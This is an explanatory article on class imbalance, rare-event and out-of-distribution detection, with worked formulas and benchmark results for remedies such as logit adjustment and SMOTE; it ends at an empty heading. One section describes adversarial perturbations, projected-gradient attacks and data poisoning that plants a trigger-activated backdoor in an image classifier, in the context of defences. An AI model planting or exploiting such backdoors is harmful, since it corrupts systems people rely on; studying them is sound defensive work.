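# Class imbalance, rare events and anomaly detection in machine learning, and their links to adversarial attacks

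## What are rare classes, anomalies and adversarial inputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "honest" or "fraudulent" for a card payment. In machine learning, a training procedure sets the program's rules by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers agree with a large set of examples that people have labelled. What the classifier can do depends heavily on these examples, which rarely cover everything equally. Class imbalance means that some classes have far more training examples than others. Anomaly detection is the task of recognising inputs that depart from the normal, including kinds of input that were absent from the training set. Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs and training data chosen to make a system fail.

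The rare class is usually the one people want to find. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* (Weiss, 2012) gives the examples of fraudulent card payments, telecommunications equipment about to fail, and flawed welds. Missing a rare case also does more harm than a false alarm. Overlooking failing equipment cuts off service, for example, while replacing sound equipment is only a nuisance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) calls events "extremely rare" if they make up less than 1% of the data. About 41% of the naturally rare data sets in the survey fall into that band, including those on card fraud and paper breaks in paper mills.

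### How training weighs the classes

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the parameters. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ returns a large number when the classifier with parameters $\theta$ gets $x$ badly wrong and a small one when it gets $x$ right. Standard training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

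Here $D$ is the distribution that the examples come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. No class appears by name in this formula, but the average splits into one term per class:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\big] = \sum_{c} P(c)\; \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid y = c\big]$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$ among the examples. So each class's own average loss enters the total in proportion to how common the class is. Weiss, in *Mining with Rarity*, an article of 2004, gives the case of a 90:10 split, in which performance on the common class counts nine times as much as performance on the rare one. At 99:1 the arithmetic becomes brutal. A change that corrects 2 in every 100 common examples and loses every single rare one still lowers the overall error rate, because it gains 1.98 percentage points and gives up 1.

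Average error is the right quantity to minimise if all errors do equal harm and future inputs arrive in the same proportions as the training examples. Minimising it causes problems when a missed fraud does more harm than an unnecessary phone call, or when something other than chance determines which inputs arrive.

The imbalance ratio, $K$, is the number of examples in the most frequent class divided by the number in the class in question, by default the rarest. There is no agreed value at which a data set becomes "imbalanced", though Weiss suggests that most practitioners would call a ratio under 2:1 marginal, one of about 10:1 modest and one above 1000:1 extreme. In one set of 937 satellite images, 41 show oil slicks, so $K$ is about 22. Data sets with many classes often have a long tail, in which a few large head classes hold most of the examples and many small tail classes share the rest.

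### Few by comparison, few in all, and none

The word "rare" covers three situations that call for different treatment, and people often run them together.

Relative rarity means having few examples compared with other classes, while absolute rarity means having few examples in total. Weiss illustrates the difference with two data sets, one with 10,000 positive and 1,000,000 negative examples, the other with 10 positive and 1,000 negative. The ratio of negatives to positives, $K$, is 100 in both. Ten thousand examples of fraud are plenty to learn from if the training procedure gives them enough weight, but giving more weight to ten examples doesn't make up for having so few.

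Collecting more data does not always help with absolute rarity either. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) examines statistical tests of whether a feature of the data depends on the class. The power of such a test, meaning its chance of detecting a real dependence, seems to follow the number of rare cases rather than the size of the whole sample, so a million more honest payments would add very little information about fraud. If the rare class becomes ever rarer as the sample grows, power levels off well below 100%. Weiss argues that the number of rare examples needed depends on the domain, the number of features in each input and the complexity of the class.

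Absolute rarity can also occur within a class that has many examples. Suppose a medical data set has equal numbers of "sick" and "healthy" patients, so that $K$ is 1. Among the sick, most have a cold and a few have botulism. A classifier may do well on the class "sick" but badly on botulism, and counting labels will not reveal this because botulism has no label of its own. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) calls this problem subclass rarity and describes it as far less studied than ordinary class imbalance.

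A novel class is one with no training examples. Most classifiers rely on the closed-world assumption, that every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data. A food classifier built this way has to label a user's selfie as some dish, because dishes are its only possible outputs. Reweighting cannot help because there are no examples to reweight, and the imbalance ratio is undefined because computing it would mean dividing by zero. The system needs a way to detect that an input belongs to none of its classes.

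### Anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, make "unusual" precise with a probability distribution over normal data. If $p^{+}(x)$ is the density of that distribution at the point $x$, roughly how much normal data one expects to find near $x$, then the set of anomalies is

$$A = \{\,x : p^{+}(x) \le \tau\,\}$$

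for some small threshold $\tau$. An anomaly is a point where normal data is thin on the ground. An anomaly detector is a system that scores how unusual an input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Hardly anybody knows the true $p^{+}$, so a detector has to estimate it, or some stand-in for it, from examples of normal data. The approach works only if normal data occupies a limited region. Anomalies need not cluster anywhere, which is why methods model the normal and treat the rest as deviation.

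Ruff and colleagues use cats to illustrate a finer distinction between anomalies, outliers and novelties. If cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense, because a different process produced it. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier, an unlikely draw from the distribution of cats. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, because the distribution itself has changed. They then set the distinction aside because methods for finding low-probability points are much the same whatever the points are called. That is reasonable for building detectors, but the distinction matters a good deal to someone who wants the dog rejected and the LaPerm recognised as a cat.

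Whether an input counts as unlikely also depends on how a system represents it. A white cat can resemble a white dog more closely than other cats when images are compared pixel by pixel. Ruff and colleagues therefore distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet, from semantic anomalies, where the object is the wrong kind. To find semantic anomalies, a detector needs features that capture traits such as whiskers and snouts, and these features are hard to learn without labels.

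In-distribution inputs come from the kind of data that a system was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish two ways for an input to be OOD. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a new class. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a classifier trained on photographs is given drawings. Most work on OOD detection tries to detect new classes, because people generally want a classifier to handle a change of style rather than reject the input. The term "OOD detector" usually means an anomaly detector attached to a classifier. It has to reject inputs from new classes without reducing the classifier's accuracy on the classes it was trained on, whereas a plain anomaly detector treats all normal data as one class.

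Large pretrained models have complicated this vocabulary. CLIP, a model trained on an enormous collection of images paired with text, can sort images into any classes a user types in. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for such a model, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means that an input fits none of the user's classes. An image can therefore be OOD even if CLIP saw thousands like it in training, so the older idea of novelty as having no training examples does not apply.

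### Adversarial examples and poisoned training data

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a neural network misclassify an image by adding a change that people can hardly perceive. They found the change by searching for one that increased the network's error. The same change often worked on a different network that had learned from different examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly, next to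 a second picture that looks the same to people but gets a different label.

Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples among the covariate shifts, which makes them a kind of OOD input. The classification is defensible, but an anomaly is defined by its low probability under normal data, while an adversarial example is defined by the attacker's intention and the input's effect on the model. The attacker also tries to keep the input as close to a normal one as possible.

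To study such attacks researchers have to limit them, since an attacker with no limits could simply replace the panda with a bus. The limit is the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, the largest change to an input that the attacker is allowed. Adversarial training, the standard defence, builds the attacker into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

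$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The symbols $\theta$, $D$, $x$, $y$ and $L$ mean the same as in ordinary training, and $\delta$ is the perturbation that the attacker adds to the input. The condition $\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon$ means that no single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In the inner "max", the attacker looks for the allowed change that produces the highest loss for a given input and model. In the outer "min", the defender chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

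In practice, training alternates between altering the image and updating the model. With the model fixed, the procedure determines whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back within that limit, and repeats. It then updates the model's parameters using the altered image and the correct label. Mądry and colleagues use this many-step attack, called projected gradient descent, instead of the single large step in Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier attack.

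The inner search finds only a local worst case, so a tiny loss does not guarantee that the model withstands every allowed change. From experiments with many random starting points, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks using the same gradient information would not do much better. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In 2017 their best networks kept a robust accuracy above 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, against the strongest attacks the group tried. Such figures apply only to the attacks tested, and can collapse under an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

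The formula takes the maximum over $\delta$ to account for a hostile choice, but it then averages the result over $D$, so common classes still count for more than rare ones.

The attacks described so far target inputs to a finished model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by when they happen, and separates these deployment-time attacks from attacks on training. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model learns something its makers did not intend. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted this way and activated by a trigger the attacker chooses. For example, a classifier might work perfectly on ordinary pictures but label any picture with a small yellow square in the corner "cat". According to NIST, a backdoor attacker must act at both stages, first planting the pattern in the training data and later adding it to an input.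 An adversarial example requires access only to the input, plus some knowledge of the model or the ability to query it. How much training data an attacker must control is an empirical question.

### What an alarm is worth

Anomaly detectors, fraud filters and attack detectors all look for rare events, and that rarity alone limits how much anyone can trust their alarms. The base rate is how often the target event occurs among the inputs a system receives in use. It differs from the imbalance ratio, which describes a training set. Engineers can balance a training set by adding or dropping examples, but this does not change the base rate.

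Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are real events, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a detector has a true-positive rate of 99%, meaning it raises an alarm for 99% of real events, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it raises an alarm for 1% of ordinary inputs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Ordinary inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
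| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses a single event. It also produces 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about 1%.

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real events that the detector catches, here 99 out of 100. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 99 out of 10,098. Accuracy is the share of all inputs handled correctly, here 99%. A detector that never raises an alarm has a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it is right about all 999,900 ordinary inputs and wrong only about the 100 events. However, its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it raises no alarms.

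Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give the general relation. With base rate $p$, true-positive rate $\mathrm{TPR}$ and false-positive rate $\mathrm{FPR}$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Precision shrinks towards zero as $p$ does, unless the false-positive rate shrinks too. In the example, raising precision to one half without losing recall would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the detector's current rate. Improving recall from 99% to 100% would barely change precision.

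In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, including ten from each of two break-ins. Even a detector that flags all 20 of those records needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The share of intrusions caught matters far less. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, catching 70% of them instead of all of them lowers precision from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm. He had no experiments on intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations and steel mills, which suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

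All of these figures are for one threshold. Lowering it catches more events but sets off more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random event above a random ordinary input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. One threshold gives only one point on the curve, but because neither rate can fall as the threshold is lowered, that point is enough to show that the AUROC of the detector in the example is between 98% and 99.99%.

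So the same detector can have an AUROC of at least 98% and a precision of 1%, because AUROC compares one event with one ordinary input, regardless of how many there are of each. If 1% of inputs were real events, half of the detector's alarms would be real, and if 10% were, about 92% would be, but its AUROC would stay the same. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing in 2015 that precision depends on the base rate and ROC curves do not. Researchers still dispute how much a high AUROC is worth. A judge who sees a "high-risk" flag for a rare kind of violence needs to know the precision, but according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), the major validation studies of tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial typically report AUROC and rarely report precision at the threshold in use.

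### Where the problems meet

Class imbalance complicates anomaly detection because rare classes and unknown classes both lie where training data is sparse, so they can be hard to tell apart. In a cat-breed classifier, a detector that flags inputs from sparse regions may reject a LaPerm, which is a rare breed, along with a dog. Tuning the detector to accept the LaPerm may also let the dog through.

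Anomaly detection is relevant to adversarial attacks because, by one definition, an adversarial example is an input unlike the training data, so a detector might catch it. However, the detector is usually a learned system too, and an attacker can target it as well as the classifier.

Class imbalance is relevant to adversarial attacks because a model learns rare classes from few examples. Small changes may push inputs from these classes across a decision boundary more easily, and a few poisoned examples may have more effect where clean ones are scarce. Both effects are plausible, but they need to be confirmed by measurement.

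Throughout this topic, it matters whether inputs are drawn by chance or chosen by an attacker. Chance draws inputs in proportion to their frequency, but Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Taming the Long Tail* that class frequencies do not constrain an attacker, who can deliberately target tail classes. Suppose a classifier is right on all 999,900 ordinary inputs and wrong on all 100 rare ones. Random draws produce an average of one error in 10,000 inputs, but an attacker who has found one of the rare inputs can submit it repeatedly and get an error every time.

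## Why do learned systems miss rare classes, and what corrects it?

A classifier can miss most of a rare class even when what it has learned is accurate. It can also miss them because frequent classes dominate its training, or because it has too few examples to learn what the rare class looks like. All three causes lead to low recall on the rare class, so it is easy to mistake one for another and apply the wrong remedy.

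### When the best boundary ignores the rare class

Suppose a classifier has to sort inputs into two classes from a single measurement, $x$. In the common class $x$ follows a bell curve centred at +1, and in the rare class a bell curve centred at −1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the common class has $K$ times as many members. If the classifier knows all of this exactly, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the common class is

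$$\log\frac{P(\text{common}\mid x)}{P(\text{rare}\mid x)} = 2x + \log K$$

The term $2x$ comes from the shapes of the curves, and $\log K$ comes from the sizes of the classes. Picking the more probable class gives the fewest errors, so the best boundary is where the two terms cancel, at $x = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log K$. Inputs to the left of it get the label "rare".

| $K$ | Best boundary | Rare class correct | Common class correct |
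|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | −1.15 | 44% | 98.4% |
| 100 | −2.30 | 10% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | −3.45 | 0.7% | over 99.99% |

At $K = 100$, the best possible classifier gets about 95 inputs wrong out of 10,000 common and 100 rare ones, and 90 of those errors are on rare inputs. A boundary at 0 would get only 16 rare inputs wrong, but also about 1,590 common ones. Always answering "common" would produce 100 errors, about five more than the best possible classifier.

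The classifier misses the rare class more often because every error counts the same. More data in the same proportions would not move this boundary, because the classifier already has complete information about the class distributions. The imbalance doesn't make the classes harder to tell apart either, since a detector that ranks inputs by $x$ has an AUROC of 92% in every row of the table. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) uses the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes so that each class counts equally. By that measure the best boundary is at 0 for every $K$.

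### How frequent classes dominate training

A real network starts untrained, and all the examples jointly determine the updates it learns from. The last layer of a typical classifier has a weight vector, which is a list of numbers, for each class. It computes a class's score by combining that vector with the features that earlier layers extract from the input. During training, each example raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of all other classes.

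Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, worked out the net effect on the first update, assuming that the network begins with equal probabilities for all classes and identical features for all inputs. If there are $C$ classes, $N$ examples in total and $n_c$ examples of class $c$, the change to that class's weights is proportional to

$$C\,n_c - N$$

With three classes of 900, 90 and 10 examples, this gives +1,700, −730 and −970. Only classes of above-average size gain on the first step. The calculation does not cover later steps, which depend on the examples that the network still gets wrong.

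Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied the end of training. They kept only the network's last layer and replaced everything below it with features that can take any values, subject to a limit on their average size. For balanced data, they proved that the best solution spreads the classes' weight vectors as far apart as possible, with equal angles between them. With unbalanced data, frequent classes make up most of the loss, so the best solution widens the angles between their vectors and narrows the angles between those of rare classes. When they solved the model numerically, the vectors of all the rare classes became identical once $K$ passed a finite threshold, an effect they named minority collapse. For any input, a collapsed network gives every rare class the same probability, so it cannot tell rare classes apart.

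The proof is weaker than the numerical result because it shows only that the differences between the rare vectors shrink to zero as $K$ grows without limit. Whether they vanish exactly at a finite $K$ remains open. The group therefore looked for collapse in two standard network designs, VGG and ResNet, and found it on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In one ResNet on CIFAR-10, full collapse required a $K$ of 5,000, which left a single image in each rare class.

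Another of their experiments is more relevant to everyday cases. They held the rare classes at five or six images each and gave the frequent classes either the same number or 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes was lower in the second case, sometimes below 10%, even though they had just as many images as in the first. So being rare relative to other classes reduces accuracy beyond the effect of having few examples.

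It is less clear how often full collapse occurs at moderate ratios. Collapse depends on weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's parameters small, and it prevents the network from fitting all of its training examples. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained in the ordinary way easily fitted all of their training examples, including those from rare classes, but failed on new inputs.

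### When a few examples do not describe the class

Suppose each input has 1,000 measurements instead of one, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres of the two classes are still two units apart. A classifier now has to estimate where each centre lies. The average of $n$ examples is typically $\sqrt{1000/n}$ units from the true centre. This error is one unit with 1,000 examples but ten units with ten examples, which is five times the distance between the classes. Counting each of the ten examples 100 times doesn't reduce the error, because it doesn't change their average.

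This is overfitting, in which the classifier learns chance patterns in its training examples that do not recur in new inputs. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) analyses two classes with bell-shaped distributions and many measurements per example, and finds that overfitting hurts the minority class more than the majority. Zhu and colleagues measured recall in a network trained on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed collection of photographs. Recall on head classes was high for both training and test images, while recall on tail classes nearly halved from training to test. The tail classes also had higher training error than the head classes, unlike in Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' results on smaller data sets.

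A larger network can reduce accuracy on rare classes, since it has more capacity to memorise their few images. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained ResNets of increasing size on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy kept rising with size on balanced data, but on unbalanced data, accuracy on the rarest classes peaked at about 20 million parameters and then fell.

### Logit adjustment and balanced softmax

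The most direct remedy for the shifted boundary is to subtract the term that shifted it. Networks produce a score $s_c(x)$ for each class, called a logit, and an operation called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Post-hoc logit adjustment leaves the trained network alone and changes how it picks an answer:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c\,\big[\,s_c(x) - \beta\log P(c)\,\big]$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the training set and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. In the two-curve example, setting $\beta = 1$ cancels the $\log K$ and puts the boundary back at 0, so the classifier recognises 84% of each class. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 100$ the boundary lies at −1.15, as if $K$ were only 10.

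Alternatively, one can put the adjustment into the training loss:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\,s_y(x)+\beta\log P(y)}}{\sum_{c} e^{\,s_c(x)+\beta\log P(c)}}$$

The signs are reversed because this version gives common classes an advantage during training and removes it afterwards. At $K = 100$ the advantage is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The network has to learn scores for rare examples that are high enough to overcome it, and in use it picks the class with the highest score. With $\beta = 1$ this loss is also called balanced softmax.

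Menon and colleagues proved that $\beta = 1$ is the right strength for balanced error, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. They tested it on long-tailed benchmarks that researchers still use. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes ImageNet-LT as having about 116,000 images in 1,000 classes, with a $K$ of 256, and iNaturalist 2018 as having about 438,000 images of 8,142 species, with a $K$ of 500. CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT are cut-down versions of balanced datasets, here with a $K$ of 100. The table gives balanced error in per cent.

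| | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Adjusted after training, $\beta = 1$ | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjusted after training, best $\beta$ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Adjusted in the loss, $\beta = 1$ | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

The gains are consistent, and the post-hoc version takes almost no extra computation, but most of the error remains. On ImageNet-LT, the adjustment removes about 4 of 53 percentage points of error. Some of the rest would occur even with balanced data, but some comes from having too few examples, which moving the decision boundary cannot fix. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model: Heavy Fine-Tuning Hurts* (2023) states the formula's assumption that a rare class's training examples look like the inputs from that class in use. A handful of images seldom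 covers enough of a class's variety to meet this assumption.

Finite data also changes the best correction strength, $\beta$. Zhu and colleagues compared values of $\beta$ on long-tailed CIFAR, ImageNet-LT, Places-LT, iNaturalist 2018 and a data set derived from LVIS, and on most of them $\beta = 1$ did not give the highest average recall. The class shares may also be the wrong quantity to subtract, because a trained network's bias toward a class may not match the class's frequency. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead corrects for the average probability that the model gives each class. Adding this correction to six existing methods on each of ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018 raised accuracy every time, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The best result on ImageNet-LT was 58.1%. More recent methods, such as those that *CUE* (2026) compares, start from CLIP, so large-scale pretraining makes up for some of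 the missing examples.

Correcting for class imbalance twice favours the rare classes too much. In the two-curve example, adding $\log K$ a second time would move the boundary to +2.30, where the classifier recognises 99.95% of the rare class but only 10% of the common one. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a milder case on CIFAR-100-LT. Logit adjustment alone reached an accuracy of 62.4% on the classes with many images and 26.1% on those with few. Adding balanced sampling raised accuracy on the few-image classes to 31.4% but cut it to 48.7% on the many-image classes, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

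Even a single correction lowers precision when the rare class stays rare in use. With $K = 100$ in the two-curve example, the original boundary gives 10% recall and 67% precision. The adjusted boundary raises recall to 84%, but it puts 1,587 common inputs on the rare side along with 84 rare ones, so precision drops to 5%. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses for classifying cells by type and found the same tradeoff. Logit adjustment improved rare-class recall about as much as the best alternatives but had the lowest rare-class precision of the six.

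Whether the trade is worth making depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Minimising balanced error at $K = 100$ treats one missed rare case as being as bad as 100 false alarms. That may suit a cancer screen, but the ratio of examples in the training set need not equal the ratio of harms.

### Why reweighting can wear off

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a factor, usually $1/P(y)$, so that every class contributes equally to the total. This changes which errors a model makes if it is too simple to classify every training example correctly. A large network often can classify them all correctly, which leaves no trade-off between errors for reweighting to change.

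Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled "dog", but the effect had almost gone after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

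A little arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose the score of the correct class leads the other by $m$. For a large lead, the usual loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight of 100 turns this into

$$100\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - 4.6)}$$

So the weight acts like subtracting 4.6 from the lead. Training can always lower the loss further by enlarging the leads, and this fixed amount matters less as they grow. For linear networks, earlier theory showed that the boundary approaches the one with the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. Its position depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formally analysed how the effect of weights fades in a wider set of models, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

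The head start in the logit-adjusted loss is also a fixed amount, so by the same arithmetic it should eventually fade too. Menon and colleagues trained for 90 passes on their larger benchmarks, which may be why it still helped.

Many systems stop training before the effect of class weights fades completely. Byrd and Lipton found that BERT, a pretrained language model, needed over 100 passes through the training data before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights, and people normally fine-tune it for three or four. Weight decay also preserved some of the effect, because it stops the scores from growing freely. The strength of a class correction therefore depends on when training stops and on the amount of weight decay, which are both unrelated to the classes.

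### Resampling and SMOTE

Resampling changes the training set itself. Random undersampling discards common examples until the classes are equal, and random oversampling copies rare ones. SMOTE, a method from 2002, makes up new rare examples. It takes a rare example $x_i$, picks one of its nearest rare neighbours $x_j$, often from the closest five, and puts a new example at a random point on the line between them:

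$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

Equalising the classes sets $K$ to 1 in the training data, so resampling addresses the shifted boundary. It also counteracts minority collapse. Fang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, copying each rare example $w$ times has the same effect as having $w$ times as many rare examples. On Fashion-MNIST with five frequent classes and a $K$ of 1,000, oversampling raised a VGG network's accuracy on the rare classes from 20% to 57%. With seven frequent classes, a ResNet improved only from 5.5% to 8.1%. These are the best results from four copying rates, and the rate that fully equalised the classes was never the best.

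Copying six pictures 1,000 times adds no information about what a seventh would look like. SMOTE creates new points instead, but they all lie between existing ones, so they can't show whether the class extends beyond the examples at hand. And if a straight boundary already separates the classes with the widest possible gap, adding these points doesn't move it.

Undersampling moves the decision boundary because it removes examples that constrained it. Byrd and Lipton found that it clearly changed their networks' predictions where reweighting didn't. However, it can discard most of the training set.

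Evidence on whether resampling helps has shifted. *SMOTE* (2011), the online edition of the 2002 paper, reports that SMOTE with undersampling beat threshold changes across the whole ROC curve when the classifier was C4.5, which builds a single decision tree. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (2022) suggests why this result didn't carry over to newer methods. SMOTE and its variants improved weak classifiers, including single decision trees and simple neural networks, but these still did much worse than a strong classifier without oversampling. *CLIMB* (2025) tested 30 methods on 73 tabular data sets and found that rebalancing often made results worse. Oversampling and reweighting did badly on the most unbalanced sets.

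### What corrections do to probabilities

Many systems have to estimate a risk, not just give a label. A model is calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the disease. Balancing the training set breaks calibration. In the two-curve example with $K = 100$, an input at −1, the centre of the rare class, has a 7% chance of being rare, but a model trained on balanced classes would estimate 88%.

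van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, showed the effect in medical data. They predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women, of whom 20% had a malignant tumour, using logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted risk factors. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. All three corrections made the model overestimate risk. For decisions to operate or refer at an estimated risk of 30% or more, the corrected models did more harm than treating nobody.

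The size of the error is predictable because equalising the classes adds $\log K$ to the log-odds of the rare outcome, where $K$ is the ratio of common to rare cases. This is 4.6 if 1% of patients have the disease and 2.2 if 10% do. In the group's simulations, the shift needed to correct the average estimate was typically at least 4.5 at 1% and at least 2.1 at 10%. Refitting one constant on the original data removed this error. But resampling had not improved AUROC, so a model that was resampled and then corrected was no better than one trained on the original data.

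Models more flexible than logistic regression might have behaved differently. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with models that included neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. None of the three resampling methods improved AUROC, which changed by −0.002 to −0.01, and the probability estimates generally got worse. The paper also describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not fully repair the damage.

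### Moving the threshold instead

If a model's probabilities are sound, a simpler way to catch more rare cases is to raise the alarm at a lower probability. In the ovarian study, the uncorrected model with a threshold of 50% caught 31% of malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, left the model's risk estimates unchanged. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared the model at this threshold with the resampled models, and all of them caught 69% to 75% of malignant tumours and correctly cleared 74% to 78% of benign ones.

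For two classes, moving the threshold is equivalent to post-hoc logit adjustment. Moving the boundary from −2.30 to 0 in the two-curve example means lowering the threshold for "rare" from 50% to about 1%. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) had already compared this method with other remedies in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*. People can set a threshold by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed cases. A hospital that treats patients when their risk is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and it can change that threshold without retraining the model.

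The best recent case for SMOTE comes from Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, who compared remedies on 45 tasks, 30 of them synthetic. The yardstick was F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when both precision and recall are. SMOTE together with a tuned threshold raised F1 by 0.076 on average over an untouched model, and a tuned threshold alone raised it by 0.059. The averages hide a split between types of model:

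| Change in F1 | Tuned threshold alone | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Small neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

For logistic regression, and for gradient boosting and random forests, which both combine many decision trees, the threshold did better without SMOTE. SMOTE's average advantage comes entirely from the small neural network, one of the weak classifiers that *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* singles out.

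Tuning the threshold also helps less when the rare class is extremely rare. In Musayev's tasks, the gain from tuning was greatest, at 0.120, when $K$ was between 15 and 40, and fell to 0.045 when $K$ was above 100. Musayev suggests this is probably because too few rare examples remain to show where the threshold should go. On a set of card payments with 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, tuning gave a random forest no benefit. A threshold also cannot change the order in which a model ranks its inputs. If the model scores a real fraud below thousands of honest payments, catching it means flagging all of them.

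### Ordinary training, done well

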